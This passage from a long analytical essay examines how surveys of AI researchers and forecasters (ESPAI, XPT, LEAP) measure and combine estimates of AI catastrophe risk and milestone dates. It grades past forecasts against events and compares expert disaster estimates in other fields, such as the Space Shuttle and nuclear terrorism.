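An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the XPT's participants than among the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic agreed but replied that a smaller effect could still be very large. If the format lowered experts' answers by a factor of 10,000 instead of 750,000, it would still turn a 5% risk into 1 in 200,000.

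Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Nobody seems to have published a test on AI researchers since then, although it would be cheap to run. AI Impacts could randomly assign respondents to four groups, answering in percentages or odds, with or without a list of rare events. If much lower answers came only from the groups that saw the list, the list, rather than the odds format, would explain the difference. One commenter proposed a variation in which people who answer in odds see common events, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die, while people who answer in percentages see rare ones.

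Such a test would show whether the format matters, but not which format is right. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people may misread odds, taking 1 in 700 for a higher risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. It also notes that percentages are awkward for probabilities below 1%, which require decimals, and that frequencies may be more useful there. A survey could avoid both problems by asking in how many of 10 million possible futures AI causes extinction, though such a large denominator might encourage tiny answers.

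The best way to choose between formats is to test them on events with known probabilities. For example, Karger suggests asking people how likely someone is to die from lightning or a falling fridge, and checking which wording produces the most accurate answers. His colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind. After a few hundred people had taken part, some formats seemed to produce more accurate forecasts than others, but Karger did not yet know whether the difference would persist. Even if it did, a format that helps people estimate deaths from lightning may not help them estimate the probability of an event that has never happened.

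### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

People tend to answer in round numbers, so answers cluster at 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Someone who writes 10% may mean anything from about 7% to 15%. Rounding has little effect on the mean, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but it makes the median insensitive to changes in opinion.

An answer of 50% can be a more serious problem. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that people often write 50% when they mean that they have no idea, just as "it's fifty-fifty" in everyday speech can mean "I don't know" rather than that two outcomes are equally likely. This might not matter much for a question about rain, but for a question about human extinction, it puts a respondent who has no opinion among the most worried people in the sample.

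Suppose that a tenth of the people who answered the ESPAI's general question wrote 50% because they had no idea. They would account for 5 percentage points of the 16.2% mean, and the mean among everyone else would be about 12.4%. The median would probably still be 5% without them, because it would only move to what is now the 45th percentile.

Some organisers try to prevent this by explaining the scale. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 50% means an event is as likely to occur as not, and that 0% means it is certain never to occur. This should discourage some people from using 50% to mean "I don't know". However, it could also discourage answers of 0%, since few scientists like to call anything certain, and someone who answers 1% or 5% instead for that reason is not more worried. It would be safer to ask anyone who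 answers 50% a follow-up question, with the options "I think the two outcomes are equally likely" and "I am unsure what the probability is".

### Is 5% a stable view or a default?

The ESPAI's unchanging median of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome could mean that AI researchers have a settled opinion, or that 5% is what people write when they want to call something unlikely.

The median can hide changes in opinion, as the 2023 answers show. That year, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%, so 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%. Nearly all of that 20% presumably wrote 5%. The share giving at least 5% could have fallen to just over half, or the share giving at least 10% could have risen to just under half, and the median would still have been 5%. This helps explain why the median stayed the same between 2022 and 2023 even though the mean fell.

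The question's format may also lead to small answers. Respondents must divide 100% among five outcomes, and "extremely bad" comes last. A respondent who gives 25%, 40%, 20% and 10% to the first four has 5% left, whether or not she has thought about extinction. AI Impacts could test for this effect by reversing the order for half of the sample. The format cannot be the whole explanation, because the direct questions about extinction have no other outcomes to fill in and also had medians of 5% or 10%.

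The median for the same outcome in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey was 2%, so the format also does not force people to answer 5%. But the median's change from 5% to 2% and back over six years is hard to reconcile with a precise and settled opinion, unless the people who answered in 2019 were unusual.

The best test of whether forecasts are stable would be to ask the same people twice. Among the 49 people whose 2016 and 2019 forecasts Zhang and colleagues could match, the date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. The date for the full samples moved only from 2058 to 2060, so a field's overall forecast can stay stable while its members' forecasts change considerably. The 14-year shift might be due to chance in such a small group. It also depended on the question format, and was detectable among people who gave probabilities for set years but not among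 people who gave years for set probabilities.

This comparison was about when advanced AI will arrive, so it does not show whether the people who wrote 5% for an extremely bad outcome in 2016 would write 5% again. For now, the ESPAI's results are good evidence that many researchers consider a catastrophe unlikely but far from impossible, though they are poor evidence that the typical researcher distinguishes a 5% risk from one of 2% or 10%.

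### Three ways to combine five answers

Even if respondents meant exactly the percentages they gave, the result would depend on how their answers were combined. The general question in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a journalist could report either one figure or another more than three times as high. The geometric mean of odds would give a third number.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. For n answers p₁ to pₙ, the geometric mean of the odds is

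O = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)

and the combined probability is O/(1 + O).

If five experts put the risk at 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%, their odds are about 0.0001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.1111 and 1.5. The product of these odds is about 0.0000000089. Its fifth root gives combined odds of 0.0245, which is a probability of 2.4%. The table compares this result with those of the other methods and shows what happens if one expert changes her estimate.

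| Method | Original answers | Lowest answer is 0.0001% instead of 0.01% | Highest answer is 90% instead of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 15.2% | 15.2% | 21.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.4% | 1.0% | 3.4% |

The median is the estimate given by the expert in the middle. It summarizes opinion well, but the expert who said 60% could have said 6% or 99% without changing the median.

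If an official thinks that one of the five experts has the right number but has no idea which, her own probability of the catastrophe should be the mean, 15.2%. Twelve of those 15.2 points come from the expert who said 60%, so the result depends heavily on whether that person deserves a fifth of the weight. Differences between very low answers, such as 0.01% and 0.0001%, barely affect the mean.

The geometric mean of odds measures how strong the experts, on average, think the evidence is. A move from 1% to 0.01% divides the odds by about 100, as does a move from 50% to 1%, so the two count about equally. One advantage of this method is that if new evidence doubles every expert's odds, the combined odds double too, which is not generally true of the mean. But as Adamczewski notes, the method is advisable only if the extreme answers can be taken at face value. The experiment on the public gives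 some reason to doubt that people who write tiny numbers have carefully distinguished them from other tiny numbers.

The method also fails if anyone answers 0%, because one zero makes the whole product zero. Analysts can replace each zero with a small number, but the result depends on the number they choose. Suppose a tenth of respondents answer 0% and the rest have a combined probability of 5%. Replacing each zero with 0.1% gives 3.4% overall, while replacing it with 0.0001% gives 1.7%. Adamczewski rejected such replacements for headline results because the choice is so subjective.

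For the ESPAI, the median better describes what AI researchers think, while the mean is arguably the better estimate of the risk, at least for someone who trusts all the respondents equally. That condition is demanding because it means giving full weight to people who wrote 50% because they had no idea, and to people who have hardly thought about the subject. Publishing the whole distribution of answers would let readers see how much the choice between median and mean matters.

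### How the choice changes forecast dates

Combining forecasts of when something will happen takes more steps. In the ESPAI, each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The analysts draw a curve through or near these points to get a probability for every year. AI Impacts has then combined the curves by taking the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each year. Adamczewski repeated the analysis of the 2023 data with different choices at each step.

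The type of curve had very little effect on the combined forecast. AI Impacts used the gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable parameters and so usually cannot pass through all three of a respondent's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski judged that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, but when he used flexible curves that matched every point exactly, the combined forecast barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

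Replacing the mean with the median had a large effect. If three of ten respondents are sure that machines will replace all workers by 2040, and the other seven are sure it will happen in 2100, the mean probability is 30% from 2040 to 2099, which reflects the disagreement. The median is 0% until 2100, when it jumps to 100%. In the real data, the median gave later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones, so it made the field look more certain than the mean did.

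Adamczewski also combined the answers about tasks with the answers about occupations, two wordings that had produced very different dates.

| Analysis of the 2023 data | 20% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Original, all tasks | 2031 | 2110 |
| Original, all occupations | 2051 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both combined | 2048 | 2103 |

If more than a fifth of respondents think full automation is practically impossible, the mean probability cannot reach 80% until some of them expect it to have happened. A mean that reaches 80% only in 2843 therefore doesn't show that a typical researcher expects to wait eight centuries. For 2080 and 2100, the probabilities for occupations clustered near 0% and near 100%, so a mean of around 50% would describe almost nobody's opinion.

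Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be worse. When respondents wrote how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of doing every task, the median was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. For occupations, the mean was about 784,000 years. A few enormous answers can outweigh all the others because the number of years a person can write has no upper limit.

Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median was better than the mean, and chose it partly because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years. Zhang and colleagues tried another method, taking the median of the parameters that define each person's curve. For their 2019 data, the probability reached 50% at nearly the same date as under the mean, but rose more steeply around that date. They also pointed out that a gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, although some respondents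 may think that human-level AI will never exist.

Some combined results average over answers that contradict each other. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which presents the 2016 ESPAI, averaged the results of two answer formats, one with set years and one with set probabilities, and the 2023 analysis did the same. Adamczewski acknowledges the objection that the researchers have no stable opinion to average, but he thinks a combined figure is still necessary because readers will otherwise choose the one they like. Of seven articles he found that cited the dates from the 2023 survey, six mentioned only the earlier date, which was for tasks, and none mentioned only the later one.

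He recommends reporting two points on the curve together with the range of opinion. The middle half of respondents gave full automation between a 1% and a 60% chance of being feasible by 2048. Earlier plots displayed the far narrower 95% confidence interval, which showed only how precisely the survey had measured the mean. A reader could easily mistake its narrowness for agreement among researchers.

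### How the figures get misreported

A median probability of 5% is the middle respondent's estimate of the chance of extinction, but it is often confused with the share of researchers who expect extinction. If 100 researchers all think there is a 5% chance of extinction, the median is 5% even though none of them expects it. If 5 are certain it will happen and 95 are certain it will not, the median is 0% even though 5% of them expect extinction.

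Even the people who run the surveys can misdescribe the percentages. An appendix by Zhang and colleagues correctly gives the median respondent's 10% for an outcome that is bad on balance, but continues "with 2% noting it could lead to human extinction". That reads as though only one researcher in fifty considered extinction possible, when 2% was the median probability of an extremely bad outcome. The Institute for Security and Technology made the same mistake in its press release, which presented a median of 33% as a share of respondents. Karger made a different mistake in his interview when he described the XPT experts' 6% for human extinction as "averaged across all of the experts". It was their median.

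Another well-known claim is that half of AI researchers think there is at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin spread a version of it in the New York Times in March 2023, writing that half of over 700 surveyed experts had put the risk at 10% or more. The figure comes from the 2022 ESPAI, which had 738 respondents, but only about 150 of them answered the control version of the extinction question, which produced the 10% median. The general version had a median of 5%.

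So the claim describes roughly 75 people who answered one version of one question. But it was not badly wrong about how researchers respond, since about half of the respondents who saw either version in 2023 gave at least 10%.

The LEAP survey's 2025 report originally put the average expert's probability of a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030 at 23%. The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" over "slow" and "moderate" as the best description of what had happened, so the panellists' answers were not probabilities of rapid progress.

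An expert's probability of rapid progress can differ greatly from the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid". Suppose she thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it does not. The average share she should expect is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If she instead gave 23% as the expected share, with the same assumptions about the panel, her probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%.

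Her best answer also depends on how the organisers grade it. LEAP penalises the square of the error, so her best answer is the average, 36%. If it penalised the size of the error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the result she considers more likely. Few respondents can have worked this out, especially as the question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it, and others probably answered as if it had asked for their own probability, so the 23% combines answers to different questions.

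The LEAP team corrected the report, which now describes the 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". Karger defended the design of the question, arguing that even if people disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, the organisers can count the panel's votes and grade the forecasts. He said that a panellist who would call any progress "rapid" could still make a useful forecast of the other panellists' votes. He added that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not undermine the report as a whole.

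These are good reasons to ask for a forecast of the panel's votes, but it shouldn't be the only question. A 50% forecast could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and trusts the panel to recognise it if it happens, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. titotal suggests first asking experts for their own probability of each scenario, then asking a separate question about the panel that the organisers can grade.

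## How well have AI researchers forecast progress in their own field?

The ESPAI asks researchers when AI will be able to fold laundry, win at poker or prove new theorems, as well as how likely extremely bad outcomes are. Nobody can check the 5% estimate for extremely bad outcomes, but many of the dates they predicted for the other tasks have now passed, so those forecasts can be compared with actual progress.

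### How to grade a dated forecast

A panel's median date for an event is the year by which the panel gives it a 50% chance of happening. If the dates are calibrated, about half of the events should happen before their median dates. Out of 32 independent events, between 10 and 22 would usually come early.

AI milestones aren't independent, because one advance can achieve several of them at once. If ρ is the correlation between any two milestones, the number of early arrivals out of n has a variance of

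(n/4) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 32 milestones and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the number that arrive early has a standard deviation of about 9, compared with less than 3 if the milestones were independent. The list then provides about as much evidence as three independent milestones would, so even 25 early arrivals would not prove that the panel was biased.

The timing of the grading also matters. Suppose a panel in 2022 gives no date earlier than 2024, and someone grades the forecasts in 2023. Some events may have come early by then, but none can be late, so comparing the number of early and late events can't show whether the forecasts were biased. It is better to compare the number of events the panel expected by 2023 with the number that had happened.

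The ESPAI asks when tasks will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do them in less than a year if it chose to. A public demonstration may therefore come a year after a task became feasible, or never, if no lab attempts it.

### The 2016 forecasts

The 2016 survey covered 32 tasks. A random subset of the respondents answered questions about each task, only 24 people in at least one case. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, respondents expected AI to be able to do 20 of the tasks within ten years.

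Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the forecasts with what AI had achieved by mid-2023. The table includes all nine tasks with a median date before 2023, which could have turned out early or late. It also includes five tasks with later dates that he counts as achieved by mid-2023. (He contradicts himself about two more, which the table leaves out.)

| Task | 2016 median date | Achieved by mid-2023? | 2022 median date |
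|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 2020 | No | 2024 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players at least half the time | 2020 | No | 2025 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects into classes | Mid-2020 | 2021 | 2025 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 2021 | No | 2027 |
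| Learn to sort lists far longer than any in training | 2021 | 2022 | 2027 |
| Answer easily Googled factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 | Mid-2026 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker | Mid-2021 | No | 2027 |
| Provide phone banking as well as human operators | 2022 | No | 2027 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
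| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2021 | 2025 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 | 2027 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2022 | 2032 |
| Explain a game-playing machine's moves to a layman | 2026 | 2022 | 2031 |

Of the nine tasks forecast to be feasible before 2023, AI had done only poker by the forecast date. If the dates were calibrated, it should have done four or five. But AI did three others within about a year of their dates, and these arguably count as on time because "feasible" allows a lab up to a year to do the work. Counting them raises the total to four of nine. The tasks with the earliest dates also tend to be those about which the panel was too optimistic, so this group should do somewhat worse than the full list.

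AI was late on the other five tasks, although phone banking was only a few months late when Alexander graded it. Three of the five are games and one is robotics. The tasks in the table that AI achieved early all involve writing text or code. The researchers therefore expected too much from AI in some areas and too little in others, and these errors roughly cancelled out in the total.

Levermore (2023) graded all 32 tasks in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He allowed a year for labs to do the work, so he used the panel's probability that each task would be feasible within five and a half years.

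| Panel's chance | Tasks | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% or more | 8 | 4 |

By Levermore's estimate, the panel expected about nine achievements, and ten happened. That is a good result, but many of the judgements are debatable. Levermore's 90% confidence range for the true number was 7 to 15. He counted the history essay as not yet achieved, whereas Alexander counted it as achieved in 2023, the year the panel had expected.

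The panel's Brier score was 0.21, where 0.25 is the score for answering 50% every time. Levermore tried making every forecast 1.5 times later or 1.5 times sooner, and both changes made the score worse. However, someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 31% chance would have scored 0.215, almost as well as the panel. That forecaster would have needed to know in advance that about 31% of the tasks would be achieved, and Levermore's method rounds most forecasts down, which worsens the panel's score. Still, the score mainly reflects a good guess about the overall pace of progress, and it provides little evidence that the researchers knew which tasks would come first.

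Levermore offers one piece of evidence that AI researchers' knowledge of particular tasks improved their forecasts. When he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31. But he did this only once, and the average over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27, so the researchers' knowledge improved their score by less than his comparison suggests.

Both gradings use only the respondents who gave years for set probabilities. The others gave probabilities for set years and often expected slower progress. For example, the first group's median date for a song good enough for the US Top 40 was ten years away, but the second group gave it only a 27.5% chance within ten years. The forecasts also depend on how the answers are combined. For beating the best Go players after training on no more games than those players have played, the first group's median was 8.5 years,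 while the published figure for both groups combined was 17.6 years. The first method puts the Go task around the start of 2025, and the second puts it in 2034. Adamczewski showed that such choices affect the date for human-level AI, and here they determine whether a forecast is already wrong.

The second group's shortest forecast period was ten years, which ended in mid-2026. Their forecasts for that period can now be graded too, which would double the evidence.

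### The 2022 forecasts

AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks again in the summer of 2022. By mid-2023, Alexander counted nine of them as achieved, all before the new median forecast dates. No task could have been late by then, because the earliest median date was 2024.

The number of tasks achieved early is more informative than the lack of late ones. Eight of the nine tasks achieved came before the date by which respondents had given them even a 10% chance. If each of the 32 tasks had less than a 10% chance of being achieved by such a date, we would expect about three at most to be achieved that early.

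Three of the nine milestones had been reached before the survey. An AI called Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, and all three judges Alexander mentions agreed that it met the description of the poker task. The 2022 respondents nonetheless expected that milestone in 2027. They may have assumed that the survey included only milestones not yet reached, or understood the task more strictly than the judges did.

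Neither explanation works as well for five other tasks, which respondents expected to take between four and ten years but ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed. Under the survey's definition, these tasks were already feasible when respondents answered, because a lab was less than a year from doing them, so respondents misjudged the present state of their field as well as its future.

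One product caused all five errors, so they should not count as independent failures. Someone who failed to foresee how good chatbots would become would have been wrong about all five. But the respondents also ranked the tasks poorly. The correlation between how soon they expected AI to achieve a task and how soon it did was only 0.1 to 0.2. They expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it still had not done so when Alexander wrote.

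AI may also be unusually hard to forecast. Alexander reports a comparison of 1,373 forecasts on Metaculus with a simple formula based on past frequencies. Metaculus, a forecasting site that gives more weight to users with good records, beat the formula by 1.25 points over all questions but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. The smaller margin could mean that AI is harder to predict, or just that these particular questions were harder.

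### Why most dates moved later

Grace and colleagues report that 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey had later forecast dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and 3 had earlier ones. The 18 appear to be the tasks in the 2016 paper's main figure. Alexander compared all 32 tasks and found that 27 had later dates in 2022 than in 2016.

Forecast dates can move later even if researchers have not become more pessimistic about AI. If a task was forecast for 2020 and had not been achieved by 2022, its new date had to be later. The forecast for laundry folding moved from mid-2021 to 2027, which was at least the right direction. Moving the forecast for poker from 2019 to 2027 was a mistake, because AI had already succeeded at poker.

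Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median task moved three years later, but because six years had passed, the expected wait was three years shorter. The wait would have shrunk by six years if respondents had kept the same dates, and not at all if they had always said "about five years from now". For some tasks it hardly changed. In 2016, researchers expected AI to fold laundry in five and a half years, and in 2022 they expected it in five.

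Alexander suggests that people choose a delay that sounds reasonable for an easy or a hard problem, whatever the year. He relates this to Platt's law, a joke that advanced AI is always about thirty years away. Some earlier evidence supports the pattern. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that both experts and non-experts most often put it 15 to 25 years in the future. If researchers estimate delays this way, their forecasts will look accurate when progress happens to match their usual delays, as it did after 2016, and inaccurate when progress speeds up.

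Two facts weaken this explanation. Only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016, so most of the change comes from comparing different people's answers. Forecast dates also sometimes move earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, they moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, and the average date moved one year earlier. Researchers evidently responded to the news, but not by enough to undo most of the previous delays.

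Forecasts for occupations changed in a similar way. The 2016 respondents expected AI to outdo truck drivers by 2027, retail workers by 2031 and surgeons by 2053, and the 2022 and 2023 surveys gave later dates for all three. The date for AI researchers moved earlier. None of the 2016 dates has arrived, so it is too early to say that AI has missed any of them.

### Mathematics and the Riemann hypothesis

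The three tasks whose forecast dates moved earlier had been among the most distant in 2016: writing a bestseller, matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition (a notoriously hard exam for university students) and proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast for the Putnam task moved from 2051 to 2027.

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its mathematics model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human score was 90. The 2016 forecast was therefore too late by about 25 years, and the 2022 forecast of 2027 by only a year or two.

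The 2023 survey added the harder task of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". Grace and colleagues report that respondents expected this to take 27 years, until 2050, longer than any other task on the list. But the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was proved with AI in November 2026.

Whether this proof achieves the task depends on what people contributed. If mathematicians suggested the strategy or repaired failed attempts, it does not meet the survey's wording. But the survey question is about when the task becomes feasible, and a lab whose system can do most of such a proof may well be less than a year from having one that can do all of it. Unless progress in AI mathematics nearly stops, the 2050 date will be more than twenty years too late.

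The theorem-proving task requires AI to routinely come up with publishable theorems and prove them, so a single famous proof would not be enough. The 2023 respondents expected this in 22 years, sooner than a solution to the open problem. They may have been wrong about the order as well as the dates, since a famous problem is already precisely stated and recognized as interesting.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

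In one of its first questions, in 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median answer was 60%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis satisfies this looser wording, so the median forecast has a Brier score of 0.16. The most optimistic quarter of experts said at least 81%, which scores 0.04 or lower, while a forecast of 30% scores 0.49.

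These scores overstate the panel's accuracy because the event happened so early. If the chance was the same each year, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 implies only about an 8% chance by November 2026. LEAP's median expert thought AI would probably do this, but didn't expect it within a year and a half.

A similar surprise occurred on FrontierMath, a set of original problems that often take expert mathematicians hours or days. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% at the end of 2024, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025.

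The wording also decided the result of a LEAP question about regulation, which asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered that foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models be suspended. The institute did not count this, because the models were already public. Someone who expected governments to intervene soon was largely right, but could still get a poor score if no government restricts an initial release in time.

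### Does faster progress mean more danger?

The 2016 respondents underestimated AI progress in language, coding and mathematics but overestimated it in games and robotics. Even if they had underestimated progress in every area, it would not follow that AI researchers also underestimate how dangerous AI is.

Suppose that progress can be either rapid or slow. The probability of a catastrophe is then

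P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow)

Someone who learns that AI progress is faster than she thought should raise her probability of rapid progress. If she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5% whether progress is rapid or slow, her overall estimate stays at 5%. It rises only if she thinks rapid progress is more dangerous, and it falls if she thinks slow progress is. An argument that faster progress means higher risk must therefore also assume that speed itself adds to the danger.

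LEAP's experts think the risk of catastrophe depends on how fast AI progresses. In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them for the probability that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If these were the only two possibilities, a person who raised her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60% should raise her estimate of the risk from 3.6% to 6.8%.

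Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters argued that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. If good laws and reliable safeguards take ten years to develop, a dangerous system that arrives in five years will precede them. This is plausible, but it assumes that work on safeguards does not speed up too. AI that can do research could also help people test other AI systems or find security flaws before attackers do. Some forecasters also expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

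The 2% and 10% are also expert opinions about a catastrophe that has never happened, so they have all the problems of the ESPAI's 5%. Nor do they show that speeding up AI would multiply the risk by five. A world with rapid progress might differ in other ways, such as weaker regulation or fiercer competition between companies, that could cause part of the extra risk.

If human-level AI arrives earlier, the risk by any fixed date, such as 2050, also rises, even if the technology is no more dangerous. But this effect does not apply to the ESPAI's question about extremely bad outcomes, which has no deadline.

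The ESPAI's respondents do not seem to have connected faster progress with greater danger. Between 2022 and 2023, their combined forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, but the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% and the mean fell. If they had believed that faster progress is much more dangerous, both should probably have risen. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions, so the wider sample is unlikely to explain the difference.

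The risk also depends on which abilities improve quickly. If the main danger comes from AI that finds security flaws or does its own research, the unexpectedly fast progress in coding and mathematics is worrying. If a takeover would require robots that can run factories and power stations, slow progress in robotics may provide some protection. The milestone record does not show which of these is right, because the tasks on the list measure ability, not harm.

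Some of LEAP's forecasts could partly test the link between the speed of AI progress and harm. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Anyone will be able to check the forecast for the scenario that happens against the FBI's figures, but people will first have to agree on which scenario that was.

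## How did expert estimates of disaster compare with events in other fields?

In some other fields, experts estimated the probability of a disaster that then either happened or did not happen for decades. These cases can show whether the experts were far off, but only if the disaster had many chances to happen.

### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the high figures and managers gave the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

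NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of at least two losses was 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was about one in a million. The record rules out the managers' estimate. It is consistent with the engineers' estimate, but also with any other risk between about 1 in 550 and 1 in 19 per flight.

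Feynman gathered the estimates after the Challenger accident, which may have led some engineers to raise theirs. A fairer test uses only the 110 later flights, one of which ended in the loss of a shuttle. Exactly one loss had a 37% chance if the engineers' figure was right and a 0.1% chance if the managers' was, so this outcome was still more than 300 times as likely under the engineers' figure.

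Estimates of the risk from the Shuttle's main engines varied widely, even among engineers. NASA's management put the risk that the engines would cause a mission to fail at 1 in 100,000, and NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000, while an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. No main engine ever destroyed a Shuttle, but even at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 135 flights without such a loss was 26%, so the flight record cannot settle this disagreement.

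The people who gave high estimates had counted past failures. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that great care might bring the risk of each rocket below 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that because the Shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They also treated the safe return of earlier flights with eroded seals as evidence that erosion was safe. The Shuttle is a good argument for trusting people who use failure records, but AI researchers who estimate the risk of extinction have no comparable records.

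### A nuclear attack that did not happen

In late 2004 and early 2005, US senator Richard Lugar sent a survey to 132 national security experts whose opinions he valued, and 85 replied. He asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" within ten years. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported a mean of 29.2% and a median of 20% among the 79 people who answered this question, but no such attack took place.

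The absence of an attack refutes only the four respondents who answered 100%, and is weak evidence that the panel as a whole was too pessimistic. If the true probability was 29.2%, there was a 70.8% chance of no attack. A sceptic who had said 1% would have given a 99% chance to what happened. The outcome therefore favours the sceptic over the panel by 0.99 ÷ 0.708, or only 1.4 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should now give the sceptic a 58% chance. Nine decades in a row without an attack, each independent of the others, would be needed to favour the sceptic by 20 to 1.

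Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) made a similar calculation in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. They started with the spread of the experts' answers and updated it to account for a decade without an attack, which lowered the mean estimate from 29.2% to 23.2%. They also describe the experts' predictive ability as poor, partly because most answers were above 10%. That criticism goes too far, because most of those answers were also below 50%, so the experts who gave them thought a decade without an attack was more likely than not.

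The survey's other questions add some evidence. The mean ten-year estimates were 32.6% for a major biological attack by terrorists, 30.5% for a chemical one and 39.8% for a "dirty bomb" that spreads radioactive material. Booker and colleagues count none of these as having happened, although insurgents in Iraq used chlorine bombs in 2007, so the chemical result depends on what counts as a major attack. If the four risks were independent, the estimates implied a 20% chance of avoiding all of them. But the risks may be linked, because a terrorist group that can make one weapon may be able to make another. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance was 60%.

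Lugar's question about new nuclear powers provides better evidence of excessive pessimism than the lack of an attack. Respondents expected an average of 4 new nuclear powers within ten years and 7.5 within twenty. By early 2025 there had been at most one, North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006. Only 3 of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question had predicted fewer than two. If countries acquired weapons independently of each other and the expected total was 7.5, the chance of seeing at most one would be only 0.5%. One country's bomb can prompt its neighbours to build their own, which makes very low and very high totals more likely than this calculation assumes. Even so, the panel clearly overestimated how fast nuclear weapons would spread.

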